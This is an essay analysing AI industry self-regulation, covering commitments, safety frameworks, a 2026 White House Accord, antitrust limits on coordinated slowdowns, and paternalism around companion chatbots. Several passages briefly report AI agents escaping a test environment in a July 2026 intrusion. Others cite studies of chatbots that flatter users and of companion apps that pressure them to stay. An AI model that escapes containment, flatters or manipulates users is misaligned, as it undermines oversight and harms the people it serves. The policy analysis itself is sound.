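Suppose an industry has five developers, and a serious accident at any one of them would cost each of the five $6 billion through lost customers and stricter government rules. A precaution that costs a developer $100 million a year would cut its yearly chance of an accident by one percentage point. This saves the developer only $60 million a year in expected losses, so no developer takes the precaution on its own. If all five take it, each pays $100 million and saves $300 million, so they have good reason to agree on a common rule.

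Each also has a reason to break the rule. A developer that secretly drops the precaution saves $100 million and loses $60 million, a net gain of $40 million. It will keep to the rule only if

q × F > $40 million

where q is the chance that the others catch a cheat and F is the penalty. If they catch one cheat in five, the penalty has to exceed $200 million. If they catch one in twenty, it has to exceed $800 million.

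Self-regulation therefore works best when the companies share a reputation, can observe each other's conduct and can penalize a member that cheats. It also works better when they believe the government will step in if they fail. Suppose stricter rules account for half of the $30 billion. If the companies stop expecting such rules, each one's gain from the joint precaution falls from $300 million to $150 million, and the reward for cheating rises from $40 million to $70 million.

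But even a scheme that meets all four conditions serves its members rather than society as a whole. Suppose an accident would also cost outsiders $300 billion, and each developer could spend $400 million on a further precaution that would cut the chance of an accident by another percentage point. Each developer's precaution would reduce society's expected losses by $3.3 billion but the industry's by only $300 million, so the members would not adopt it. Self-regulation can stop developers from undercutting each other's precautions, but it gives them no reason to count harm to outsiders unless that harm would also hurt them through lawsuits, lost trust or new laws.

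### Reactors, chemicals and stockbrokers

Other industries have tried self-regulation for decades. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 convinced American nuclear operators that one more accident could end their industry, and they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations by the end of that year. The American chemical industry launched Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers, dates from 2007 but continues a system that began in the 1930s.

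| | Nuclear institute | Responsible Care in the 1990s | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reputation | Very strong | Strong | Moderate, since customers can change brokers |
| Observation | Regular inspections by a team that includes other operators' engineers | Companies assessed themselves | Examinations and trading records |
| Penalties | Poor grades in front of other chief executives, higher insurance premiums | Practically none | Fines, suspension, expulsion from the trade |
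| Public regulator | Licenses reactors and can shut them | Enforces general pollution and safety law | Approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its decisions |

Joseph Rees studied the nuclear institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) and thought it had made reactors considerably safer. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to around one by the mid-1990s. The government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so the institute deserves only part of the credit.

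The institute also needed the government's help with its most difficult member. It had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then told the owner's board that management was to blame, and the company's two top executives soon left.

The best statistical evidence on industry self-regulation comes from Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme, and much of it is unfavourable. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They used the government's register of toxic emissions, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant with the norm for its size and line of business. Dirtier companies were more likely to join,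 and members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that such schemes are hard to sustain without explicit penalties.

Companies chose whether to join, so the comparison might reflect which companies joined rather than the effect of membership. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the scheme. But in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they found that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by about two thirds.

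The economics of externalities would predict this difference between the two results. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while the neighbours breathe most of the emissions. If the estimates are right, the scheme helped members avoid harm to themselves but did little for other people.

FINRA has much stronger powers. Federal law requires almost every firm that sells securities to the public to belong to it, so an expelled broker can't keep selling to the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. Even so, *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of those who misbehaved lost their jobs, but 44% of these found another job in the industry within a year. Nobody can say how much worse misconduct would be without FINRA,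 because there is no similar country without one to compare with.

A catastrophe at any AI developer would lead to new rules for all of them, as a nuclear accident would for nuclear operators. But most nuclear operators in the 1980s were local monopolies, so a utility could help its neighbour run a reactor safely without losing customers to it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers, and an embarrassing failure at one can bring business to the others.

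### Promises on paper

In July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including testing before release, sharing information about risks and protecting models from theft. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the pledges as a bridge to government action, so at the time the companies could expect public rules to follow.

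*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies using a detailed marking scheme based on the eight commitments. Companies earned points for what they had publicly disclosed about their conduct. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

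These scores measure disclosure, so a company that protects its models well but doesn't disclose how would also score zero. A sensible company would say less about security than about any other subject. But a company can break a promise with little consequence if outsiders can't check it, so the low score is a fair criticism of the commitment even if some companies kept it.

Employees of AI companies know things about their companies' systems that outsiders don't. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies hold a lot of private information about the risks of their systems, have only weak obligations to share it with governments, and can't be relied on to share it voluntarily. They asked the companies to stop using contracts that forbid criticism,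 to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish staff who go public when other channels fail.

Leaks remain an important source of information. In September 2026, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored security concerns its staff raised months before the Hugging Face intrusion (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The newspaper had seen emails in which executives called for faster testing. A rival or a customer could not have learned this in time to respond.

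### Safety frameworks and the promise to pause

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies promised to write such frameworks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set.

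*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 52%, which suggests that many gaps are inexpensive to close, since at least one competitor has already closed them. The study assessed the quality of the frameworks, not whether companies follow them.

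In its original framework, Anthropic promised to pause the development of more powerful models if it lacked the safeguards its policy required. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and replaced the framework with a version built around published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

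The change makes commercial sense. In Gan's model, a developer that slows down alone loses much of its chance at the prize but reduces the danger only modestly. A company with a comfortable lead can wait, but frontier developers rarely have one, so the new condition may seldom apply. OpenAI had already added a similar provision to its own framework in April 2025, reserving the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

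These clauses allow a company to relax its safeguards when a rival is reckless, so a single careless developer could lead several others to loosen theirs. The clauses don't commit a company to slow down when a rival is careful, so they differ from the conditional restraint that Fudenberg and Koh describe, in which each firm slows down because the other does.

Anthropic broke no agreement by rewriting its policy, because nobody else was a party to it. It lost some goodwill but faced no larger penalty. The episode is evidence that a company will give up a burdensome promise if its rivals have not made the same one. It doesn't show that Anthropic has stopped caring about safety, since it paused some of its riskier training in August when no promise required it to.

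A 2025 California law requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, and they can be fined up to $1 million for a violation. For a company that earns tens of billions of dollars a year, the publicity would probably hurt more than the fine. The law also lets developers change their frameworks if they publish the changes and their reasons, so a company can usually amend an inconvenient promise before breaking it.

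### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a document titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", better known as the White House Accord. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* sets out the four things that each company promised to do:

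- Monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and make sure that they do not hack into other systems.
- Give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and to fix any problems.
- Hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls.
- Set up an independent committee of its board of directors to oversee the work and receive the reports.

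The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards and accepted that it might one day make sense to turn the four steps into law.

The promises are well suited to addressing failures like the Hugging Face intrusion. An auditor who examined a company's test environment before July might have noticed that agents could escape it. A board committee that receives the auditor's report can't easily claim later that it didn't know about the problem.

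They are much less suited to harm that mostly falls on outsiders. The directors on the committee normally owe their duties to the company, so they have good reason to limit its losses from an accident but much less reason to spend extra to protect other people. The Accord also sets no limit on how fast the companies may go, and in Gan's model, companies keep racing if they are audited but have no speed limit.

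The companies can also largely choose their own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord does not define "independent auditor" or set rules for conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that designed its controls to audit them, or request an audit too narrow to cover the main risks. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the omission is easy to confirm in the Accord's text.

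The Accord included no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The threat of federal regulation is also weak. Duball reports that the president continues to oppose legislation and that Congress is at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that rapid technical progress had made an earlier congressional report's proposals obsolete. A company that ignored the Accord would have more to fear from a state government, a court or the press than from new federal rules.

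The FTC is the one federal body that might enforce these commitments. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, argues that the commission can act against companies that break commitments like these. The legal basis is deception, and National Law Review's *Caught in the Middle* explains that the FTC looks for a claim or omission that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and matters to the consumer's choice. If a developer tells customers that an outside auditor checks its controls, and no auditor does, the case is fairly simple.

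Most of the Accord would be harder to enforce this way. Nobody can say exactly when controls stop being "robust", and a company that publicly withdraws a promise before breaking it arguably hasn't misled anyone. According to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*, the administration also instructed the FTC in its 2025 AI plan not to pursue theories of liability that unduly burden innovation, though the commission still brings cases over false claims about AI products.

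The FTC's dealings with Facebook show how long it can take to hold a company to its promises. In 2011 the commission accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises to users, and the company settled without a fine under an order to improve its privacy practices. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. A penalty of that size would deter most companies, but it came eight years after the first complaint, which is a very long time in AI.

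CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that by December 2026 officials and all the signatories, with SpaceX representing Elon Musk's AI business, had met and agreed on deadlines. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards, and it will "aim" to have its board committee review compliance. It is therefore too early to judge whether any company has kept the Accord. Because the standards are internal, each company may still set its own.

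### Amodei's proposal and Meta's answer

The Accord followed a more ambitious proposal, which Dario Amodei published on 12 September 2026 in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He was especially worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and wanted developers to slow it down until safety could catch up.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, developers would let outside evaluators work inside their companies, with extensive access to their most advanced systems. Second, developers would coordinate on the pace of progress. Third, governments would cooperate so that foreign developers slowed down too. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first step, and OpenAI promised to match it. Thomas (2026), in *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*, reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both endorsed Amodei's call within hours.

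The order of the steps is sensible because rivals can't hold each other to a slower pace unless they know what the others are building. An evaluator inside each company could tell them that without revealing how the company is building it. But the promised evaluators are there to assess safety, so they would help with pacing only if they also reported on progress to someone the other developers trusted.

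Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, rejected the second step. Three days later he wrote that "every lab has the responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely and can act by itself, according to the Associated Press' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He argued that developers who neglect alignment will fall behind because customers don't want agents that ignore their instructions, and that developers face large legal liability if their models cause harm. He said Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to work on safety and security, without asking anyone else to wait. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) adds that he supported independent evaluators and wanted a larger and more varied supply of them.

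Zuckerberg is right that a company can delay a product on its own and that customers dislike disobedient agents. But his argument covers only harms that customers notice or that courts can make the developer pay for. It is weakest for the catastrophes that worry Amodei, which may come without warning and cost more than any company owns.

Meta's record shows how slow liability can be. Thomas notes that, shortly before Zuckerberg's post, the company had agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by American states that it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children, though it admitted no wrongdoing. Managers will notice a sum that large, but children had already been using the products for well over a decade when Meta agreed to pay it.

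The Accord is closer to Zuckerberg's position than to Amodei's. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that Zuckerberg pitched the idea at a state dinner and then wrote the first version. Under the Accord, each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, and none is asked to wait for another. Amodei still signed it, but Microsoft and Amazon, which attended the meeting, did not.

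### Why agreeing to slow down may be illegal

American antitrust law bars competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Suppose three developers each spend $10 billion on a new model every six months. If they agree to each release only one a year, each saves $10 billion a year. None of them loses customers, because the others have slowed down too, but buyers wait longer for a better product. The developers would profit from this agreement even if it did nothing for safety, so a court has reason to distrust them when they say its purpose is safety.

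American courts have heard such explanations before. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big carmakers of using a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay introducing them. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt and agreed to stop. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous. It held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and only Congress could make an exception.

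A developer may still slow down on its own without permission, and may take into account what it sees its rivals doing. The pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model would therefore be lawful if the firms never agreed to it. Companies may also lobby together for a law that slows all of them. They can usually share safety research and write technical standards too, as long as they don't use them to fix prices or shut out competitors. But discussing how fast each will go is legally risky, because a company that breaks antitrust law may owe its victims three times their losses, and in serious cases its managers can go to prison.

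Amodei therefore asked for antitrust permission to coordinate. The Justice Department could help by stating in a letter that it does not object, but a customer or an excluded rival could still sue. Full protection would probably require a new act of Congress, or use of an existing law that lets the president approve agreements between companies for national defence.

Antitrust enforcers are unsympathetic to requests for exemptions. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. His suspicion is reasonable, since the companies that would decide how fast AI develops are the ones already ahead. But refusing exemptions would block the one form of self-regulation that addresses speed directly. Lawmakers could reduce the risk of abuse with an exemption that covered only defined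 steps, such as a limit on the size of training runs, expired after a year or two, and required a public official to attend the discussions.

### A standards body without a public regulator

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also been working on their own standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September and that the body was modelled on FINRA. The Information's later *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

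According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the authority might set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. Certification would fill the gap that Desai found in the Accord. Common rules for reporting incidents would also make conduct easier to observe, since each company currently decides how much to tell the others.

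However, the founders have not said what the authority could do to a member that broke its rules. They originally wanted federal oversight, but the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. FINRA can expel a broker from the trade because federal law requires brokers to belong. Without a similar requirement for AI companies, one expelled from the new authority could keep selling the same models.

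Public supervision also protects FINRA from antitrust claims. Courts have often let brokers and exchanges follow joint rules that might otherwise violate antitrust law, because the Securities and Exchange Commission reviews those rules. If a private AI authority without such supervision told its members not to deal with a company that failed its tests, that company could sue them for organizing a boycott. The authority might then avoid penalties altogether, as Responsible Care did in the 1990s.

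Meta's absence would be a further weakness. Gold (2026) reports in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea. Without Meta and the Chinese developers, members would worry that costly standards would drive customers to non-members, so they would tend to choose cheap ones. As of 4 December 2026, the three companies seem not to have announced a launch.

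New pledges have kept appearing. In November, ten AI companies and six governments signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security". BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* says that the companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. Google and Meta did not sign, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the promises. On 4 December, King Charles presented a set of principles at Buckingham Palace that AI companies had helped to write. One is that developers and the businesses that use their models should share responsibility for foreseeable harms. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) notes, however, that the principles were not meant to shape future regulation.

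A company can sign whichever of these documents burdens it least. Google and Meta accepted the Accord, which lets each company write its own controls, but not the Paris text, which commits its signatories to common technical standards. Each new pledge adds some public pressure, but overlapping pledges also make it harder for customers and journalists to track who has promised what.

### Speed, expertise and the interests of incumbents

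The best argument for self-regulation is that it is fast. The six companies signed the Accord 17 days after Amodei's essay, while Congress could not agree on a bill. A private body can also revise a test within weeks of discovering a new danger. Johnson complained that a congressional report had become obsolete, and the same can happen to a detailed statute.

The companies also know more than anyone else about how their models behave. Their engineers designed the safeguards and have seen them fail. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the Accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for governing frontier AI, but thinks it leaves other questions unanswered.

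Critics reply that the companies may use their speed and knowledge for their own benefit. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that somebody has to make sure developers' decisions serve the public interest. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, wants strong liability and regulation because the American people bear the consequences of the developers' race. Both object to the limit shown in the example of the five developers, whose common rule left out harm to outsiders.

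Lina Khan's main concern is market power. In *We Must Regulate A.I. Here's How* (2023), written while she chaired the FTC, she warned that the spread of AI could strengthen a few dominant companies that control the computing power and data others need. She compared this moment to the mid-2000s, when governments let new internet companies grow with few restrictions and ended up with enormous concentrations of private power. On this view, a safety body run by the leading developers would give them another way to control the market.

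The cost of compliance alone can keep competitors out. Suppose certification costs $50 million a year, whatever the size of the company. A developer with $50 billion in revenue would pay 0.1% of it. A start-up with $200 million would pay 25%, and might have to sell itself to a larger company or give up. If big customers insisted on certified models, certification would in practice be mandatory, even if it were officially voluntary. Desai also worries about assessments that small firms can't afford, and thinks requirements should match the risk.

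Exempting small developers would remove much of this burden. Few of them can afford to train a frontier model, so the exemption would reduce safety little for now. It would have to depend on a model's capabilities rather than the company's size, because a small firm with a sufficiently capable model can still cause a major disaster. The leading developers could still write standards that suit their own methods, for example by requiring safeguards that work only when the developer keeps control of the model. That would exclude open-weight models like the one Hugging Face used to investigate the July attack. Such a requirement might be justified for the most dangerous models, but the companies that sell closed models should not be the only ones to decide that.

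## Paternalism, protection of third parties and the case for laissez-faire

If the companies that sell closed models should not write the rules alone, the obvious alternative is a law. The usual objection is that it would be paternalistic, because adults choose to use AI and officials should not overrule them. Whether this objection succeeds depends on whom the law would protect, and supporters of regulation often give several answers at once. For example, *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous* (Washington Examiner, 2026), by Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, moves within a few paragraphs from national security to children who treat chatbots as friends to the political bias of AI companies.

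### Whom a rule protects

The nineteenth-century British philosopher John Stuart Mill held that the only good reason to restrict people's freedom is to stop them from harming others, and that their own good is not enough. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* starts from this rule, known as the harm principle.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a rule is paternalistic when its only justification is that it makes people better off, and those people would prefer not to have it. A standard example is a law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets. Dworkin calls this pure paternalism, because the law restricts the same people it protects. In impure paternalism the law also restricts others, such as sellers who are banned from selling a dangerous product to willing buyers. A ban on flattering chatbots for adults would be impure paternalism, because it would restrict the developer only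 to keep users from something they want. A pollution law is different, because a factory's neighbours can't avoid the smoke by declining to buy anything.

A government might also override the public's wishes because it thinks people underrate a danger. In that case the mistake concerns a risk that everyone shares, rather than a product that each person can refuse.

The argument from externalities needs only the harm principle. In the first invented example, further testing cost $150 million and saved outsiders $720 million in expected losses. The testing would be worth its cost even if customers were perfectly informed about the model and voters about AI.

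Using AI is not the same as consenting to the danger it creates, so users may need protection as well as outsiders. Suppose that 700 million people each gain $500 a year from AI, and that their combined use creates an expected harm of $600 a year to every person on earth. Each user is then $100 a year worse off on balance. But a user who gives up AI loses the $500 and reduces his own expected harm by less than a millionth of a dollar, so every user keeps using it.

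A rule that the harm principle permits may still be unwise. Mill accepted that a merchant may ruin a rival through fair competition. He also wrote of "a definite risk of damage", which clearly covers fraud and break-ins at other companies, but people can reasonably dispute whether it covers extinction from AI.

### AI companions and agreeable chatbots

The harm principle can't justify protecting an adult from a chatbot that hurts only him. AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner, are a hard case because many people enjoy them and some seem to benefit. De Freitas and colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) that talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person.

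The effects of heavy use may be worse. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

The evidence about flattery is better. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. A developer that follows its customers' preferences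 will therefore supply too much flattery. Part of the harm falls on the other person in the conflict, and that part is an externality.

Developers do correct flattery when it is obvious. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it had made the model excessively flattering, and admitted that it had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions. Developers may have less reason to correct milder flattery, which is less embarrassing and could sell better than candour.

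Whether the state may step in depends partly on how freely people choose these products. Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus Paternalism*, quotes the philosopher Joel Feinberg's test, under which the state may prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is largely involuntary, or for long enough to find out whether it is. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, calls this kind of view soft paternalism. Hard paternalism would also override choices people make freely and with full information.

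A soft paternalist has little reason to stop an adult who knows he is talking to a machine and likes its company. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users complained that the company brought it back for paying customers. Many of them knew what they were getting. The case for intervening is stronger when a product manipulates its users. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that when users said goodbye, companion apps responded in more than a third of cases with guilt, hints about what the user would miss or other pressure to stay. The case is also stronger when a user has become delusional, since he may no longer understand what he is choosing.

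Labels and default settings interfere less than bans do. Suppose that 1,000 adults use an AI companion. Each year it is worth $100 to each of 900 users and does $1,500 of harm to each of the other 100, so the group loses $60,000. A ban would bring the total to zero. If the developer instead had to switch on a protective setting that any user could turn off, the 900 would turn it off, at an inconvenience worth $5 each. The group would gain $55,500 a year if 80 of the vulnerable users left the setting on and avoided the harm, but would lose $34,500 if only 20 did. The default beats the ban if more than 43 of the 100 keep it. Nobody knows whether that many would, and the most dependent users may be the first to turn it off.

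Children are an easier case in principle. Mill excluded them from his argument for liberty, and few liberals think a 12-year-old's choice of companion deserves the same respect as an adult's. The Washington Examiner essay claims that 42% of children use chatbots for companionship, but gives no source. The figure probably comes from a 2025 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, in which 42% of high-school students said that they or someone they knew had done so. The share who have done so themselves could be much lower.

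California and New York were among the first states to regulate companion chatbots. Since January 2026, California has required companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to disclose that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might be misled. Companies must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexual content. Injured users can sue. New York requires similar reminders and suicide procedures for users of all ages. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2025 because he feared it would keep minors from using chatbots altogether. Character.AI then chose to bar under-18s from open-ended chats.

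The California duties towards minors apply only when a company knows a user's age, so a company that never asks can avoid most of them. But if companies are required to ask, adults have to prove their age, and small companies may not be able to afford the checks. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) mentions a Mississippi law that makes social networks verify ages. Bluesky, a small network, stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon said it didn't have the means to comply, while the larger platforms could afford to stay.

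### When the public underrates a danger

Most American advocates of AI safety rules are not currently asking officials to overrule the public. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. People may want less caution once they learn what they would give up for it, but the poll makes it hard to argue that only elites want safety rules.

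The public could still change its mind, for example if AI began to cure diseases, and experts would then have no special authority to overrule it. They can estimate the chance of a catastrophe, though their estimates differ widely, but how much risk is worth taking for a cure is a question about values. Similarly, an engineer can tell a town that its bridge has a 1% chance of collapse, but this expertise doesn't give the engineer the right to decide whether people should drive across it.

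An elected legislature has a better claim to decide, because voters can remove it if they dislike the result. This safeguard is weak when a mistake is irreversible. Foreigners and future generations would also bear the risk but cannot vote. Even among voters, a majority that accepts a danger imposes it on the minority, so the harm principle applies again. But a minority veto would hurt sick people who might have benefited from faster progress. Since everyone lives with the same level of risk, no arrangement can give each person the level they prefer.

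Leaving AI unregulated doesn't return the decision to the public either, because the developer with the lowest estimate of the danger can start a race that others may join even if they think racing is unwise.

Feinberg's allowance for temporary intervention suggests that a legislature could restrict a dangerous activity for a fixed period, publish the evidence and then vote again. Tyler Cowen doubted that people learn much from such delays. In a passage quoted in an essay from the think tank CIRSD, he asked what people would have learned by suspending social media for six months in 2006, when its effects were hardly obvious. They would probably have learned very little, since those effects depended on millions of people using it for years. People can learn more from a pause that developers use for laboratory tests, like OpenAI's in September.

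### The case for leaving AI alone

The best-known statement of the laissez-faire case is *Why AI Will Save the World*, a 2023 essay by the investor Marc Andreessen, published by his firm, a16z. Andreessen wanted AI companies to build as fast as they could, with no government protection from competition. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that he described fear of AI as a moral panic that joins sincere "Baptists" to opportunistic "Bootleggers". The names come from an old account of Prohibition, in which preachers supplied the moral case against alcohol and smugglers profited. Huddleston's *No, AI Is Not About to End the World* (2026) similarly argues that there are better solutions than shutting down innovation.

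A claim can be true even if the people making it profit from it, so the Bootleggers' motives don't settle how dangerous AI is. Andreessen also has a financial interest, since a16z invests in AI companies. He wrote that AI is "controlled by people, like any other technology", but this became harder to believe after OpenAI's agents left their test environment in July 2026, so his economic arguments deserve more attention than his reassurances about safety.

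The strongest argument for laissez-faire is that developers collect only a small share of the benefits they create. William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators captured only about 2.2% of the value of their innovations. If that held for AI, an innovation that earned its developer $10 billion would create about $455 billion of value, of which about $445 billion would go to others. It would have to cause that much unpriced harm to cancel the unpriced benefit, so taxing or delaying it could easily do more harm than good.

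But society loses only the benefits that a safety rule prevents or delays. At a discount rate of 5% a year, delaying $455 billion of benefits by three months costs about $5.5 billion, and some patients may die waiting for a treatment. The delay would be worthwhile if it allowed for a test with a 50% chance of preventing a $90 billion accident, but not if the test was useless. Nordhaus's figure is also an average over many industries and decades, so it is a poor guide to the benefits of any particular AI model.

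Defenders of laissez-faire also argue that regulators know too little to choose well. Dickinson relies on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who thought good decisions required local knowledge that no central authority could collect. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) give an example in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*. The European Union's first draft of its AI Act, from early 2021, ran to more than 100 pages and never mentioned large language models. Less than two years later, ChatGPT had made them the main concern of AI policy.

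Companies know more about their products than regulators do, but they have less reason to investigate harm to third parties. If nobody funds research into that harm, the market lacks the information too. The final EU AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose models, which the draft had omitted, although the correction took three years.

An early rule may do lasting damage if it fixes the wrong standard. Bryan and Teodoridis write that American engineers were studying dozens of kinds of nuclear reactor in the 1950s. By 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission accepted applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and its safety rules suited those designs. Light-water reactors became the dominant type worldwide, though experts at the time did not consider them the most promising design for either safety or efficiency. A limit on the size of AI models could do similar damage if larger models turned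 out to be easier to align.

However, markets can settle on a poor design even without a safety regulator's influence. In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), Robin Cowan traced the success of light-water reactors largely to the American navy, which chose them for submarines and gave them a head start that other designs never overcame. Bryan and Teodoridis sensibly advise regulators to set goals rather than methods. For example, a rule that AI agents must not escape a test environment leaves engineers free to choose how to contain them.

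Dickinson thinks most new rules are unnecessary because general law already applies. As he puts it, "Fraud is still fraud." Courts have adapted old principles to one invention after another, while legislators have repeatedly panicked over new media such as comic books, film and video games. His argument is persuasive for harms that victims can trace and companies can pay for. It is much less persuasive for a catastrophe that could destroy the courts themselves, which none of the inventions he lists could have done.

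### Who would write the rules

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Economists call this regulatory capture. Dickinson explains it with the political scientist Mancur Olson's theory of lobbying. If a rule costs 100 million customers $5 a year each and gives the whole $500 million to three companies, each company has about $167 million a year at stake. The companies will therefore hire lobbyists, but no customer will do so to save $5 a year.

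People with very different politics share this worry. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites both the investor Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's partner at a16z, and the writer Cory Doctorow for the warning that government intervention could mainly protect the leading AI companies and their profits. *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026) discusses Horowitz's belief that open-weight models are critical for security, innovation and competition, and what might happen if a few developers came to dominate. Doctorow has campaigned for years for tougher antitrust enforcement, so fear of capture has led him to want a different kind of government action rather than less.

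A regulatory threshold that at first covers only the largest companies can later cover small ones too. Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by about two thirds every year. At that rate, a regulated capability that costs $1 billion to reach today would cost about $37 million in three years and $4 million in five. The large developers would then have an interest in keeping the threshold unchanged. Cédric O, a co-founder of the French developer Mistral, warned during the debate on the EU's AI Act that a heavy burden could kill his company, which then had about 20 employees.

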